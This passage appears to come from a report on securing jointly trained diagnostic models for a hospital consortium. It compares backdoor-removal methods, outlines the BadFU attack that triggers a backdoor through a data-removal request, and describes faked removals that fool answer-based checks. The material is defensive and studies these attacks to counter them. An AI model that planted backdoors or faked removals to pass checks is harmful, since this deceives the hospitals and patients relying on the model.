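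Li and colleagues compared seven ways of removing a backdoor from a CIFAR-10 model that ten participants had trained on very different mixes of images:

| Method | Accuracy afterwards | Backdoor success afterwards | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 80.0% | 0% | 7,892 |
| FedCARE | 79.4% | 0% | 200 |
| FedOSD | 79.3% | 0% | 479 |
| FedSE | 62.7% | 8.7% | 1,381 |
| FedEraser | 78.3% | 12.6% | 1,429 |
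| MoDe | 73.5% | 25.9% | 3,438 |
| NoT | 77.7% | 38.6% | 4,023 |

Two shortcuts matched retraining, but four left a backdoor that sometimes still worked. The repair stage was particularly risky. When the researchers replaced FedCARE's restricted repair with ordinary federated averaging, the backdoor worked on 45.8% of marked images. They attribute this to the model drifting back towards its earlier state.

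FedCARE has a serious drawback for this purpose, because the participant being removed must run the reverse training on its own records. A hospital whose records an intruder had altered could do this if it had kept the altered versions. A hostile hospital could refuse, or falsify this step too.

The FedUP method repairs a model without the malicious participants' help. The coordinator compares the latest updates from malicious and honest participants, finds the large parameters that differ most between the two groups, and sets a small percentage of them to zero. The honest participants then continue training. In an experiment by Romandini and colleagues, two of five participants with differing data had planted a backdoor. The rate at which the model gave their false labels fell from 93% to 5%, compared with 4% after full retraining. The repair took two rounds instead of 40, and accuracy on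 ordinary images fell from 75% to 73%.

This is impressive for a group about the size of the six hospitals. However, the method requires that the coordinator can see individual updates and has already identified the culprits correctly, and that more than half of the participants are honest. The attackers were also still sending poisoned updates when the coordinator removed them. If a hospital had returned to honest training before anyone noticed, its latest update might contain nothing for the method to find.

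The two research groups also report different results for NoT, which reverses the sign of some parameters before retraining. Romandini and colleagues report that it removed the backdoor, though more slowly than their own method. Li and colleagues, whose participants had more varied data, found that the backdoor still worked on 38.6% of marked images. *MUBox* (2025), an evaluation of unlearning methods, finds that their success in removing poisoned data varies significantly with the type and setting of the attack. For a diagnostic model, unlearning seems best used as a temporary repair while the hospitals retrain.

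Attackers can exploit the removal of data from a trained model. *BadFU* (2025) describes a participant that behaves normally throughout training and then activates a backdoor by asking the coordinator to remove some of its data. After any removal, the hospitals should test the model as thoroughly as they would a new one.

### Checking that the contribution is gone

A coordinator might claim to have removed a contribution when it had only changed the model's answers. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) describes two fakes of this kind. One retrained only the final layer, so that the model's answers seemed confused on the data it was supposed to have forgotten. The other detected specific test cases and gave them answers typical of unfamiliar data. Checks based only on the model's answers accepted these fakes 97 to 98% of the time.

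Their alternative compares the internal calculations of the old and new models on the records that should be gone and on a matched set that should remain. A genuine removal should change the calculations more for the first set. This check was right 98.9% of the time when the removal request covered a whole class of images and 94.9% when it covered individual images. It rejected more than 99% of the faked removals.

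Zhou and colleagues did not test the check on federated learning, where different hospitals would hold the two sets of records. The hospitals would have an advantage over customers of an online service, because each has the complete model and can examine its internal calculations.

A backdoor's disappearance is also limited evidence that a model has forgotten a participant's data. *TAPE* (2025) reports that when a model no longer responded to any of the backdoored examples, it was still around 80% accurate on the genuine data meant for removal. The test shows that the model has forgotten the backdoored examples, but not that it has forgotten the rest of the hospital's data. The backdoored examples matter most for safety, but a tester can check them only after finding the trigger.

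The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) warns that a model can pass one check and fail another, so a provider can present only the favourable result. The hospitals should therefore agree on the checks before they need them.

Cryptographic proof would be harder to fake but can be slow. In *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026), verifying a removal with one zero-knowledge method took about half an hour on MNIST and nearly seven hours on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. The paper reports that its own method adds negligible time. For a small model, having an outside auditor watch the retraining might be simpler.

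For credit models with several suppliers, *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) lists a technique that lets firms certify to one another that a backdoor is gone.

### Signed logs and the coordinator

To support the claim about the coordinator, the hospitals need a log that the coordinator can't change without being noticed. The entry for each round could contain the signed updates and digital fingerprints of the model before and after the round. A fingerprint is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. Each entry also includes the fingerprint of the previous entry, and every hospital keeps a copy of the log. If the coordinator later altered the entry for round 20, that entry's fingerprint would no longer match the one recorded in round 21.

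A second organisation could use the log to repeat the coordinator's calculation, but it would then see the updates too. If the updates must stay hidden, the coordinator could instead prove cryptographically that it followed the agreed rule. Either check is especially useful to rival lenders, because their coordinator may be a competitor.

The log also helps identify who was responsible for a bad update by showing which hospital's key signed it, but it doesn't show who used the key. If the hospital has kept its training records and random settings, an auditor can repeat the training step. Repeating it can't prove intent, but a result that matches the signed update, apart from small rounding differences, points to a problem in the records. A different result suggests that someone replaced the update or changed the software.

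These are established techniques, but there is little published evidence of hospitals using them together in joint training.

### Outside testers and standards

The hospitals' own engineers are likely to test the attacks they had in mind when they chose the defence. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers, too, usually evaluate defences in isolation and against few attacks. Their public benchmark includes 15 attacks and 17 defences, so it is a good starting point, but an attacker can also study it.

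An outside team could look for attacks that nobody has published. The consortium would give the team control of one simulated hospital and full knowledge of the aggregation rule, then ask it to exceed the stated limit on harm or plant a backdoor unnoticed. The coordinator's staff should not know which training runs contain an attack. Some runs should contain none, because otherwise the staff could get a perfect score by raising the alarm every time. If the team planted 20 backdoors and the staff found them all, the 95% upper bound on the share they miss would be 14%. This bound assumes the backdoors are independent, which is doubtful when one team designs them all.

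The testers could describe their attacks using the terms in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and covers malicious updates in federated learning. This would help the hospitals state exactly which attackers their claims cover. But the taxonomy doesn't specify how many tests to run or how much lost accuracy is acceptable.

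Certification offers less help. An organisation can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. A certificate would be some evidence that a hospital has sound procedures, but not that the shared model could withstand an attack by that hospital. There appears to be no certification scheme specifically for jointly trained models, so a small hospital that can't afford its own testers has to rely on what the consortium reports about itself.
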